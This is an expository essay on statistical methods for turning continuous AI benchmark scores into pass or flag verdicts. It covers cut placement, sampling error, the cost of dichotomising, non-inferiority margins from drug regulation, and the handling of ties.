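# Turning a continuous evaluation score into a pass or a flag: where to put the cut and how sure the verdict is

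## Scores, margins and flags

Most evaluations of AI models produce a number. A benchmark, for example, is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers, and its score is the share of items a model gets right. The people who use the score often have to choose between two actions. A developer releases a model or holds it back, and a regulator accepts a safety claim or asks for more evidence. Somebody therefore has to set a cutoff and decide what verdict to give on each side of it. Evaluators of AI models now have to work out where the cutoff belongs and how far to trust a result close to it, which examiners and medical statisticians have argued about for decades.

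### The terms and the rule

A *score* is the continuous result of an evaluation, and a higher score is better unless stated. The *reference* is the value against which an evaluator sets the score: a fixed standard, the result of a baseline model, a human result, or the result of the same model under another condition. The *margin* is the score minus the reference. The *cut*, which other writers call a threshold, cutoff or pass mark, is the value at which the verdict changes, and a *flag* is the adverse verdict. With m for the margin and c for the cut, the rule is:

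flag if m ≤ c

A model passes if its margin is above c. When the pass mark applies directly to the score, the reference is zero, so the margin equals the score.

Scores on a few hundred items move in steps, so a score sometimes equals the cut, c, exactly. This rule flags such ties, whereas *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, passes a run that scores exactly 85%. Across its 1,463 runs of 19 model configurations, the same scores give a pass rate of 53.86% with the cut at 75%, 31.72% at 85% and 7.38% at 95%. The order of the models hardly changed, at least for cuts between 75% and 90%, so the choice of cut affected the verdicts far more than the ranking.

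### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from an unseen, unlimited population of similar questions. The *true margin* is the margin over that whole population. A test on 200 items estimates it, and another 200 items would give a slightly different estimate. The difference between an estimate and the true margin is sampling error.

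Whether this error matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for the broader accuracy are wider because they account for how the questions were selected, and some pairs of models differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the broader universe. A verdict about a model is nearly always a claim about its broader accuracy, since people deploy models to handle questions outside the benchmark.

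A model's answers to the same question can also differ from run to run, even at zero temperature, the setting that should remove randomness. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing business AI agents, uses the software engineering term "flaky" for release checks that rest on a single run.

The *standard error* measures the typical size of the sampling error. It is the standard deviation that the margin would have across many fresh sets of items. An evaluator can estimate it from one set by dividing the standard deviation of the item results by the square root of the number of items, so quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error. The usual *95% interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed margin. If many evaluators each drew their own items and built such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true margin.

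Sampling error can produce two kinds of wrong verdict. A *false flag* is a flag on a model whose true margin is above the cut, and a *missed flag* is a pass for a model whose true margin is at or below it. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) describes the same two errors for a release gate, which can reject a model that meets the deployment requirement or clear one that violates it. Because nobody observes the true margin, an evaluator cannot tell from a single test that either error has occurred. The evaluator can, however, calculate how often the rule would make each error for a given true margin.

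### An example with 200 items

Suppose that a model answers the same 200 items under two conditions. Its result under the first condition is the score, and its result under the second is the reference. Each answer earns 1 or 0, so the difference on any item is +1, −1 or 0. It is +1 on 24 items, −1 on 16 and 0 on the remaining 160. The arithmetic is short:

- Margin: (24 − 16) / 200 = 0.04.
- Standard deviation of the differences: √(40/200 − 0.04²) = √0.1984 ≈ 0.445.
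- Standard error: 0.445 / √200 ≈ 0.0315.
- Normal 95% interval: 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0315, or about −0.022 to 0.102.

The variance calculation divides by the number of items, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) does. Miller divides by one less than the number of items, which gives a standard deviation of 0.447 and a standard error of 0.0316. The interval is the same to three decimals either way.

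Both works recommend taking the difference item by item before averaging. Hard items tend to be hard under both conditions, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. If the two scores were 70% and 66%, treating them as results from unrelated sets of items would give a standard error of about 0.047, 50% larger than the one from item-by-item differences.

With the cut at zero, the margin of 0.04 is a pass, but a narrow one. If eight of the 24 gains had been ties, the margin would have been zero and the verdict a flag. The interval also includes zero, so the data are compatible with a true margin slightly below zero, in which case the verdict should have been a flag. By Miller's sample-size formula, if the true margin is 0.04, an evaluator needs about 970 items for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

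*Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), from the job-search company Indeed, compares five small models' scores with step-by-step reasoning and with direct answers on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject benchmark. It gives each model's margin between the two methods in mathematics (1,351 questions) and biology (717 questions), with five runs of each. Four of the ten margins have confidence intervals that include zero. A rule with its cut at zero would flag two of those four, with margins of −0.6 and −0.2 percentage points, and pass the other two, with margins of +0.6 and +0.4.

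The standard error of 0.0315 assumes that the items are independent, which is often untrue. Answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error in the example were half its proper size, the correct value would be 0.063, and the interval would widen to about −0.08 to 0.16. When a second language model marks the answers, its errors add to the uncertainty, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding items does not reduce them.

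### Why the verdict is less stable than the score

If a model's true margin lies exactly on the cut, about half of fresh tests will flag it, because their margins scatter to both sides. Using more items narrows the scatter and makes the score more precise, but the verdict is still about as likely to be a flag as a pass. With 200 items like those in the example and a true margin of zero, the flag rate is about 53%, slightly over half because ties count as flags. With 20,000 items, it is about 50%.

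Let p be the probability that a fresh test flags the model. Two independent tests disagree if one flags the model and the other passes it. This can happen in two orders, each with probability p(1 − p), so the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p). It peaks at one half when p is one half. The table applies this formula to the example's standard error, using the normal curve and ignoring ties.

| True margin above the cut, in standard errors | The same distance in the example | Probability of a flag | Probability that two tests disagree |
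|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 0.031 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.063 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.094 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If the model's true margin equaled the observed 0.04, about one new test in ten would flag it, and two new tests would disagree about 18% of the time. Adding test items narrows the band around the cut where disagreement is common, but it cannot help a model in the middle of that band.

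Lee, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Investigation of Various Reliability Statistics*, split an 80-item examination into two balanced halves and compared the verdicts for 3,000 examinees. Everyone had sat both halves in one session, so mood and fatigue were the same and most of the disagreement came from the items. With a cut that about 30% of examinees passed, 13.0% passed one half and failed the other. On a second examination, with 31 items in each half and a cut that about 50% passed, 23% did. The second examination was less reliable, and its cut lay where examinees' scores were most crowded, so the two figures do not show how much each cause contributed to the higher rate.

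Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, gives a formula for a related quantity, the probability that a test puts someone on the correct side of the average. The probability is 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π, where R is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. As R falls to zero, the probability falls to one half, which is no better than guessing. At an R of 0.7, which testers often treat as the minimum, it is about 82%, so nearly one person in five is put on the wrong side. At 0.9 it is still only 90%.

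Even with perfect marking, a verdict can depend on which elements happen to be on the checklist. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) separates whether a judge's verdict is correct on the checklist in use from whether it would stay the same with another sample of elements. Zhu applied a standard statistical model to error-free marks for 180 short answers, each with a ten-element checklist. Relative to a wider domain of possible elements, an estimated 75 to 85% of verdicts were correct, depending on the cut. These figures depend on the model and on answers Zhu built for the purpose, but they isolate the error that comes from using only ten elements.

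A small change in score can change the verdict. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) reports two runs of the same AI memory system on 500 questions, with 479 and 475 correct answers. A rival system's published score was 478. With that as the reference and the cut at a margin of zero, the first run passes and the second is flagged. Marking the first run's unchanged answers again gave 478, a tie, which is also flagged. Chanhnourack was testing his own company's product, and the two systems differed in model and prompt, so the results don't establish which is better.

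A verdict's stability depends largely on how far the score is from the cut, and verdicts far from it can be very stable. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports that two decisions held when archived tests were re-run. At least 13 results would have had to change to reverse one of them, and the paper makes no claim about close decisions. In *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark of website building, the score varied between repeated runs by more than its designers had allowed for, but the pass-or-fail result stayed the same in all fifteen cases tried. That is a small sample, and fixed checks on the captured web page decide the pass, so the result is weak evidence about a cut placed on a noisy score.

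Some evaluators add a third outcome, an *undecided verdict*, for when the data don't show whether the true score is above or below the cut. For example, in *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, the leading model scored 92.7%, but its interval of 87.1 to 96.0% included the 95% cut.

### Four views and three disputed questions

Evaluators disagree about whether to turn a score into a verdict, and how. Some would publish the score with its uncertainty and make no cut. Others put the cut at zero margin and flag any model that does no better than its reference. A third group derives the cut from the consequences of false and missed flags, or from expert judgement of what is good enough. A fourth would fit the cut to cases whose correct verdict is already known.

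Setting a cut raises three further questions. What is wrong with choosing or moving it after seeing the results? How should a reader interpret a bootstrap probability, which is the share of random resamples of the observed items in which the margin is at or below zero? And how should an evaluator publish that probability beside a flag?

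## The view that no cut should be made

Some evaluators would publish the score, its reference, the margin and its interval without a cut, and let readers draw their own conclusions. Much of the case for this comes from medical statistics, where researchers have long turned measurements such as age or blood pressure into "high" and "low" before analysing them. Statisticians call this *dichotomising* and have worked out how much information it loses.

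### How much information a split loses

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether models with higher benchmark scores get fewer user complaints. One method is to fit a straight line relating complaints to scores across all the models and measure its slope. A simpler method is to split the models at the median score, then divide the difference in average complaints between the two halves by the difference in their average scores. Both methods estimate the same slope, but the split is less precise. Its *efficiency* is the variance of the line-fitting estimate divided by the variance of the split estimate, so at 50% efficiency the split needs twice as many models to be equally precise.

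Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, give the formulas. Take n cases, scores with a variance of 1, and a scatter around the line with variance σ². Then:

- Variance of the slope from the full scores: σ²/n.
- Variance of the slope from a median split: 4σ²/(nd²), where d is the distance between the average scores of the two halves.
- Efficiency of the split: d²/4.

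In a normal distribution, the two halves average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations above and below the mean. That makes d² equal to 8/π and the efficiency 2/π, or about 64%, so 1,000 split scores estimate the slope about as precisely as 637 unsplit ones. The efficiency is 75% for scores spread evenly over a range and 49% for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. Gelman and Park also compared the top 27% of normal scores with the bottom 27%, ignoring the rest. This raised the efficiency to 81%, but they recommend it only as an extra summary for general readers.

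The 64% figure is too high if the original scores are no longer available. In Gelman (2015), *Gary McClelland agrees with me*, the psychologist Gary McClelland points out that the formulas hold the scatter constant, which is correct only when the correlation is zero. Someone who has only the labels "high" and "low" cannot account for differences within each half, so those differences add to the scatter. With a correlation of 0.5 between score and complaints, the share of information kept falls to about 57%.

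Pass marks also tend to lie away from the median. Herschtal (2023), in *The effect of dichotomization of skewed adjustment covariates*, studied clinical trials that adjust for a patient characteristic, and derived the share of the characteristic's information that remains after it is split in two at any given point. For normal data the share is φ²/[τ(1 − τ)], where τ is the proportion of cases below the cut and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut.

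| Cases below the cut | Information kept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 35% or 65% | 60% |
| 20% or 80% | 49% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% |
| 5% or 95% | 22% |

Herschtal found that when data are strongly right-skewed, the best place to split them moves from the median to about two-thirds of the way up the distribution.

All these losses occur when somebody replaces the scores with verdicts and then analyses the verdicts. Printing a flag beside the full score loses no information, because readers can still analyse the score. The loss of information is therefore a decisive reason not to publish verdicts alone, but only a weak reason not to publish them with the scores.

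### The cliff effect

A published verdict may still get more attention than it deserves. With the cut at 85%, a score of 84.9% gets a flag and 85.1% gets a pass, though the gap is far smaller than the sampling error of most benchmarks. A score of 99% gets the same pass as 85.1%. The *cliff effect* is the tendency to treat nearly equal results on either side of a cut as different in kind. The best-known example involves the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers often treat 0.049 as a finding and 0.051 as a failure. Sauerbrei, Perperoglou and colleagues (2020), in *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, similarly criticize medical models that assign very different risks to nearly identical patients on opposite sides of a cut.

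Publishing an interval does not reliably remove the cliff effect. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) found that the classic drawing of a confidence interval left the effect in place and may have increased it. Violin plots, which taper towards the ends of the interval, and gradient plots, which fade, reduced it. The paper does not establish how much participants were thinking about the evidence in two categories, rather than only reading the graphs that way.

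This is awkward for anyone who publishes a score and an interval with no cut, because readers can use the end of the interval as one. In the earlier example with 200 items and a standard error of 0.0315, the interval for a margin of 0.060 starts just below zero, at −0.002. With one more item in the model's favour, the margin is 0.065 and the interval starts at 0.003. A reader who asks only whether the interval includes zero will treat these two results as opposites, so the way the evaluator draws the uncertainty can create a sharp cutoff even when the evaluator gives no verdict.

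### What the REMARK guidance recommends

When studies choose their own cuts, their results can be hard to compare, as has happened with tumour markers. These are features of a cancer, such as the amount of a protein in its cells, that doctors use to predict the course of the disease. In *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide to a 20-item checklist for reporting such studies, Altman, McShane and colleagues (2012) note that almost all published studies split marker values into two groups, and that the cuts vary too much for sound comparison. In studies of the protein p53 in bladder cancer, the cut for a positive result ranged from 1% to 75%. Sauerbrei and colleagues cite a review that found 19 different cuts for a single breast cancer marker.

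Altman and colleagues accept that decisions require categories but say that statistical analysis does not. They strongly discourage splitting a marker for analysis, even at a pre-specified cut, because doing so loses information. A cut chosen from the data also adds bias. If doctors need risk groups, researchers should first fit the model to the full measurements and then form the groups. Under the checklist, authors should state how they handled the marker and how they chose any cut they used.

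*Reporting of prognostic markers* (2003) encourages researchers to report results on the original scale, and points out that exact values for each patient would let others re-analyse studies that used different cuts. An AI evaluator can likewise release the result for every item, so that readers can apply any cut they like.

The medical guidance thus supports only part of the no-cut view. It advises researchers against using cuts in the analysis but allows a cut when somebody has to act.

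### Someone will make the cut anyway

Most decisions about AI models, such as whether to release one, buy one or switch on a safeguard, have only two possible answers. Developers can release in stages, but each stage is another yes-or-no decision. Whoever decides must treat some scores as good enough and others as too low, so they are using a cut even if they never write it down.

If the evaluator publishes no cut, each reader makes one privately. With the margin of 0.04 from the earlier example, one buyer might accept the model because the margin is positive, and another might reject it because the interval includes zero. Both rules are defensible, but an outsider cannot tell which one a buyer used or whether the buyer would have applied it to a rival product. The problem is worse when a developer judges its own model without a written cut, because the developer can decide what counts as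 good enough after seeing the result.

Defenders of the no-cut view can reasonably argue that readers have different things at stake. A company that wants a model to sort its email can tolerate failures that a hospital cannot, so any single published cut would be wrong for many of the people who relied on it. This is a sound reason for the publisher of a general benchmark to leave the cut to readers, but it does not help a developer or a regulator that has one decision to make and knows what depends on it.

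Some medical researchers also think that a cut can be worth the information it loses. *Categorisation of continuous exposure variables revisited*, a response to a large study of blood sugar in pregnancy, criticises splitting measurements but grants that the study was big enough to keep sufficient statistical power. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* (2026) defends cuts in a coronary care unit with few adverse events to study. There, a model that uses the full measurements can be unstable and require assumptions the data cannot support. The paper calls cuts based on clinical reasoning a pragmatic compromise and admits that they sacrifice detail.

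An evaluator can sometimes report a pass rate without this loss. *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* describes how to calculate the proportion of cases below a cut from the mean and standard deviation of all the measurements. If an AI agent's scores across runs were normally distributed with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points, about 31% of runs would score above 85%. The estimated proportion is as precise as the mean, but its accuracy depends on how well the assumed distribution fits the scores.

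### What a pass rate can measure

Sometimes people care about the pass rate itself, not just as a less precise substitute for the mean. Suppose one agent scores 90% on half its tasks and 50% on the other half, while a second scores 80% on every task. The second has the higher mean, 80% against 70%. But if work is usable only when it scores at least 85%, the first agent delivers usable work half the time and the second never does.

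Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built EverydayBench around this idea. Its 77 tasks ask for complete pieces of work, such as a travel plan or a product comparison. A language model scores each component from 1 to 5. A run passes if the weighted average of these scores is at least 4.25, or 85% of the maximum, and no component scores below 3, the level for partial fulfilment.

The pass rates given earlier for different cuts came from 1,463 runs. Each configuration, meaning a model paired with the software that runs it as an agent, ran each task once. Huang and colleagues also compared the rankings at each cut using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

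| Cut on each run | Runs that pass | Correlation with ranking by mean score | Correlation with ranking at the 85% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.86% | 0.916 | 0.974 |
| 80% | 44.09% | 0.909 | 0.979 |
| 85% | 31.72% | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| 90% | 18.39% | 0.823 | 0.942 |
| 95% | 7.38% | 0.753 | 0.868 |

The ranking by pass rate is close to the ranking by mean score, with some exceptions. GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code software came seventeenth by mean score and eighth by pass rate, while GPT-6 Luna in Codex came eighth by mean score and tenth by pass rate. Luna passed more tasks at the 75% cut (48 against 40). Sol passed more at 85% (25 against 23) and at 95% (8 against 4). Sol's results were more uneven, with more failures and more excellent work. Huang and colleagues say the ranks differ because a pass rewards complete results and gives no partial credit.

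The exact ranks are somewhat uncertain. The Qwen Code configuration tied for eighth place, and with 77 tasks, a pass rate near 32% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Chance probably also explains part of the weaker agreement at the 95% cut, because very few runs pass there and two configurations have no passing runs. The rule about components made little difference. Without it, five more of the 1,463 runs would have passed, and raising the minimum from 3 to 4 would have lowered the pass rate to 28.78%.

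Huang and colleagues had two people score a sample of components, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. That supports the component scores, but it doesn't show that work becomes usable at 85%, so that users would find a result at 86% acceptable and one at 84% unacceptable.

### Cutting each run and cutting the model's score

EverydayBench applies its cut to each run and then averages the verdicts, so each configuration ends up with another continuous score, such as the 54.55% of the two joint leaders. Many benchmarks do something similar when they mark each answer right or wrong. A release rule instead applies a single cut to the model's overall score and produces one verdict.

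Noise matters less when each run gets its own verdict than when one cut is applied to the overall score. When Huang and colleagues had the same outputs scored again, a run's score varied with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, enough to move a run near 85% across the cut. One changed verdict shifts a configuration's pass rate by 1.3 points, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel. A cut on the overall score produces a single verdict, which a small change in the score can reverse.

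Cutting each run's score also loses information. *Let Continuous Outcome Variables Remain Continuous* found that splitting an outcome gives less precise estimates, which also vary with the cut. If run scores were normally distributed and two systems differed only by a small shift in their average, Herschtal's formula would apply here too. A cut that 68% of runs fail, like the one at 85%, would keep about 59% of the information, so comparing pass rates would need about 1.7 times as many tasks as comparing means. When systems' scores are distributed with different shapes, as with the Qwen Code and Codex configurations, the mean and the pass rate measure different things, so a more precise estimate of one cannot replace the other.

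An evaluator can mark each run as a pass or a fail and still refuse to do the same for the model. EverydayBench, for example, ranks agents by the share of tasks they complete but sets no minimum share that an agent must reach before anyone should rely on it.

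## The view that the cut belongs at zero margin

Supporters of a zero cut accept that a verdict is needed, and they pass a model whose margin is positive and flag one whose margin is zero or less. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper on software for comparing models, describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the higher one better. That is a zero cut with a rival model as the reference, though few people who apply it would call it a choice of cut.

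### What the sign means

A negative margin means that the model did worse than its rival, worse than guessing, or worse after the conditions changed, depending on the reference. A pass mark of 85%, by contrast, has no meaning until somebody explains why 85% is enough. *Worse than Random* (2026) compares methods of choosing which input variables to keep in a dataset and finds that none is uniformly better than choosing at random, a result whose importance is clear without a pass mark.

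Drug regulators use the same boundary. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance for companies from the FDA, the US drug regulator, starts with trials that compare a new drug with a placebo. The hypothesis to reject is that the drug's effect minus the placebo's is zero or less, and a trial usually succeeds if the whole 95% interval for that difference lies above zero. According to the FDA, such a result can be interpreted without information from outside the trial, provided the trial is unbiased.

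A cut at zero also leaves no number to tune. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory, performs as well as the original. None stated in advance how large a loss would still count as equal. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited the result itself. Without a definition of "negligible", a reader can check only whether there was a loss.

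### The reference sets the cut

Since the margin is the score minus the reference, flagging a margin of zero or less is the same as flagging a score at or below the reference. Raising the reference by 0.05 therefore raises the pass mark by 0.05. A model that scores 0.70 passes against a reference of 0.66, with a margin of 0.04, but is flagged against a reference of 0.71, with a margin of −0.01. An evaluator who picks the reference after seeing the results has also picked the pass mark after seeing them, even though the published cut is still zero.

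Two common baselines can put the same score on opposite sides of zero. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Inferring Dietary Behavior Change Receptivity from Egocentric Images* (2026) tests whether a classifier can use pictures of where people eat to predict their answers to questions about changing their diet. On one question, the classifier was right 23.3% of the time. Random guessing scored 19.1%, and always giving the most common answer scored 27.2%, so the margin is +4.2 points against the first baseline and −3.9 against the second. On another question, the margins are +7.5 and −9.3.

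Sometimes a higher reference corrects for luck. If a developer tries ten prompts on the same 100 yes-or-no items and reports the best result, luck will push that result above 50% even if the model is guessing. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) calculates that the best of ten random guessers would score 57.5% on average. A reported 56% would therefore pass against the usual reference of 50% but fail against this fairer one. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that human references vary too, since whether a model counts as "human-level" depends on which people sat the test.

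Defenders of zero can reply that an evaluator should name the reference in writing before the test, and that some questions allow only one. For example, to find out whether compression harmed a model, the evaluator has to compare it with the uncompressed original. This is a good reply, but zero leaves nothing to tune only if the evaluator has also fixed the items, the marking and the settings. When Singh changed the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, the same model's score on a mathematics benchmark moved from 0.232 to 0.566. Singh also compared two compression methods that each use a small sample of text to set the compressed weights. Drawing a different sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

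### Differences too small to matter

Suppose the earlier test had 200,000 items instead of 200, and changed answers still made up 20% of them. The model gains 19,800 answers and loses 20,200, so its margin is −400/200,000, or −0.002. The standard error is 0.447/√200,000, or 0.001, so the margin is two standard errors below zero and the 95% interval just excludes zero. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the model is worse than the reference, but the estimated difference is only one answer in 500. A cut at zero would flag this model just as it would flag one that lost a fifth of its answers.

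The *smallest difference that matters* is the smallest gap that would change what somebody does. evaluma's software tutorial *Evaluating a Benchmark from a Bayesian Perspective* suggests asking how small a gap would have to be for you to treat two models as interchangeable. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gives 0.05 as a tolerable gap for a robotics benchmark and 0.01 or less for medical imaging. It also recommends repeating the analysis with half and double the chosen value, and reporting all three results if the conclusion changes.

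If switching to a new model is expensive, an evaluator can set the cut above zero, so that the model passes only if its gain justifies the expense. If the new model is cheaper or simpler, the cut can go below zero to allow a small loss.

### The non-inferiority margin

Drug regulators have worked with cuts below zero for decades. When a serious disease already has an effective treatment, giving patients a placebo would be unethical, so companies test the new drug against the existing one. The trial must show that the new drug is worse by no more than an amount set in advance, called the *non-inferiority margin*, Δ. Δ is different from the margin m, which is the trial's result. The cut is at −Δ, and the trial succeeds if the whole 95% interval for m lies above it.

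In the example with 200 items, the interval ran from −0.022 to 0.102. The model would meet this standard with an allowance of 0.03 but not 0.02. The model tested on 200,000 items would meet it with either, although the data also indicate that it is slightly worse than the reference. Similarly, the FDA says a drug can be measurably inferior to its rival and still meet the non-inferiority standard.

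The FDA justifies Δ in two steps, which its review of reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, illustrates:

- **The whole effect of the existing drug (M1).** In pooled placebo trials, the older drug streptokinase reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval starting at 2.1. The FDA took the cautious figure of 2.1.
- **The largest acceptable loss (M2).** As a matter of clinical judgement, a new drug had to keep at least half of that benefit, so Δ was 1.05 points.

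The trial ruled out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points, and the FDA approved reteplase.

M1 puts the cut at −2.1 against streptokinase, which amounts to a cut at zero against a placebo. If streptokinase still saves at least 2.1 patients in 100, a drug that is less than 2.1 points worse must be better than a placebo. This depends on streptokinase working as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones, which a trial without a placebo group cannot test.

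M2 is more clearly a judgement, and EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, objected to it when the FDA published draft guidance in 2010. EFSPI argued that ruling out a loss of M1 should be enough, since that shows an effect above zero. Requiring only this, it said, would remove a subjective and often poorly understood decision. According to Citeline's trade press report *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the final version did not redefine M2.

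Regulators also disagree about what may influence the choice. The FDA allows a wider M2 if the new drug has fewer serious side effects or another advantage, and it accepts that the practical size of a trial may affect the decision. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), released as a draft for consultation, rejects widening the allowance for advantages that a company merely expects, or picking an arbitrary allowance because a trial of feasible size could meet it. In its worked example, an existing drug beats placebo by 10 to 16 units, so an allowance of 4 preserves at least 60% of the cautious estimate of 10. The agency adds that a percentage is not a clinical justification, because losing a modest share of a large benefit can still seriously harm patients.

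AI evaluators have begun to borrow the method. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares decision models with an allowance of two percentage points, and recommends a smaller allowance where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allows a compressed coding model to lose three points, about 16 of 542 tasks. One model size met that standard easily, but two others narrowly missed the usual 5% significance level, with p-values of 0.051. An allowance for small differences therefore moves the cliff effect to −Δ rather than removing it.

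Supporters of zero can fairly object that the choice of allowance can decide the verdict. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found statistically detectable differences between the two languages for four models. The largest was 4.8 points, but the paper called them all practically equivalent because its allowance was 10 points in each direction. With an allowance of three points, the largest difference would not have qualified. *PRISM* (2026) adopted an allowance of seven points at a reviewer's suggestion, after its researchers had seen the outcomes, and rightly labelled the analysis exploratory. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages choosing an allowance this late, because a company can hardly prove that the results did not influence the choice. An evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing Δ beforehand or, as *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*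 (2026) suggests, by choosing it on one part of the data and testing on another.

Zero has a worse problem when the hoped-for result is no change. If a compressed model is exactly as good as the original, its 95% interval will lie wholly above zero only 2.5% of the time, however many items the test has. If the evaluator allows for some loss, a test with enough items gives such a model a good chance of passing. From the typical rate of changed answers in 1,707 comparisons, Singh calculates that the test needs 825 items at an allowance of three points, 1,855 at two and 7,420 at one. Halving the allowance quadruples the number of items needed, so no number would be enough at an allowance of zero. With the numbers Singh gives, a test of an equally good model has an 80% chance of ruling out a loss as large as the allowance. Singh offers them for claims of equivalence, which also require ruling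 out an equally large gain, and the chance of ruling out both is only about 60%.

### When the sign depends on the scale

For a single task, the sign of the margin is the same on any sensible scale. If the score is higher than the reference, the difference is above zero and the ratio is above one. When an evaluator averages over several tasks, the sign can depend on the scale. Suppose a model scores 0.10 on task A and 0.80 on task B, against references of 0.05 and 0.90. The table compares three averages, each defined so that a positive number favours the model.

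| Scale | Task A | Task B | Average | Verdict at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in scores | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.025 | Flag |
| Log ratio of scores | +0.69 | −0.12 | +0.29 | Pass |
| Log ratio of error rates, with the sign reversed | +0.05 | −0.69 | −0.32 | Flag |

The model doubled its successes on task A and its errors on task B. None of the three calculations is wrong, but a ratio of scores gives great weight to the change on task A and little to the change on task B, while a ratio of errors does the opposite.

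The FDA faced a related choice between differences and ratios when it set allowances. If one trial cuts the rate of heart attacks from 10% to 5% and another cuts it from 6% to 3%, the ratio is the same, but the difference is five percentage points in the first trial and three in the second. Deaths after heart attacks were falling as general care improved, so a fixed allowance in percentage points could have become larger than the whole benefit of the older drug. The FDA therefore used ratios for later clot-dissolving drugs. It required the tenecteplase trial to rule out a death rate 1.14 times that of the rival drug, and the trial's upper limit for that ratio was 1.104.

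An evaluator can also choose the scale by asking what the score is worth to its users. If every solved item has the same value, the difference is the natural measure because it counts items gained and lost. Ratios make more sense when users care about proportional change, but they exaggerate small changes near zero, where going from one correct answer to two counts as a doubling. When tasks use different units, evaluma first rescales each one to run from 0 to 1 so they can be averaged, though the average then depends on where the evaluator puts the ends of each scale. The evaluator needs to record the choice of scale before the results are known, for the same reason as the choice of reference. If tasks A and B matter to different people, separate margins are more useful to them than an average.

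### What to do with a tie

The rules "at or below zero" and "below zero" give different verdicts when a margin is exactly zero, which happens often on benchmarks. In Singh's collection, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, or 8.5%. In 128 of those 145, the two models got different items right, but the gains and losses canceled out.

Ties matter more on short tests. Suppose, as before, that a model is truly equal to its reference and 20% of answers change. On 200 items it ties about 6% of the time, so letting ties pass lowers the flag rate from 53% to 47%. On 20 items it ties about 20% of the time, and letting ties pass lowers the flag rate from 60% to 40%. Ties also raise the bootstrap probability, because it counts resamples with a margin of exactly zero.

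Whether to flag a tie depends on the claim. If a developer says that a new model is better than the old one, a tie does not support the claim, so flagging it is reasonable. If the question is whether a changed condition harmed the model, a tie is not evidence of harm, so flagging only margins below zero fits better. The FDA groups an effect of exactly zero with the failures, while the European draft groups it with the successes. This makes no practical difference to the regulators, because both require the whole interval to lie above zero, but it matters to anyone who uses only the sign of the observed margin. Evaluators should apply either rule to counts of correct answers, because rounded percentages can create false ties.

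### Twenty-five models equal to the reference

Suppose 25 models are all truly equal to the reference. Each has about an even chance of a flag, so a cut at zero flags 12 or 13 of them on average. If the results are independent, the count will usually be between 8 and 17. If all 25 are compared with a single result from one baseline model, the count can be much further from half, because a lucky run by the baseline lowers every margin. A reader could mistake a split of 12 flags and 13 passes for a difference in quality between the models.

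Requiring stronger evidence changes the number of flags without moving the cut from zero. The table gives the expected number of flags among 25 models, using the normal curve and ignoring ties.

| Rule | Models two standard errors worse | Models equal to the reference | Models two standard errors better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if the margin is zero or less | 24.4 | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| Flag unless the whole 95% interval is above zero | 25.0 | 24.4 | 12.1 |
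| Flag only if the whole 95% interval is below zero | 12.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

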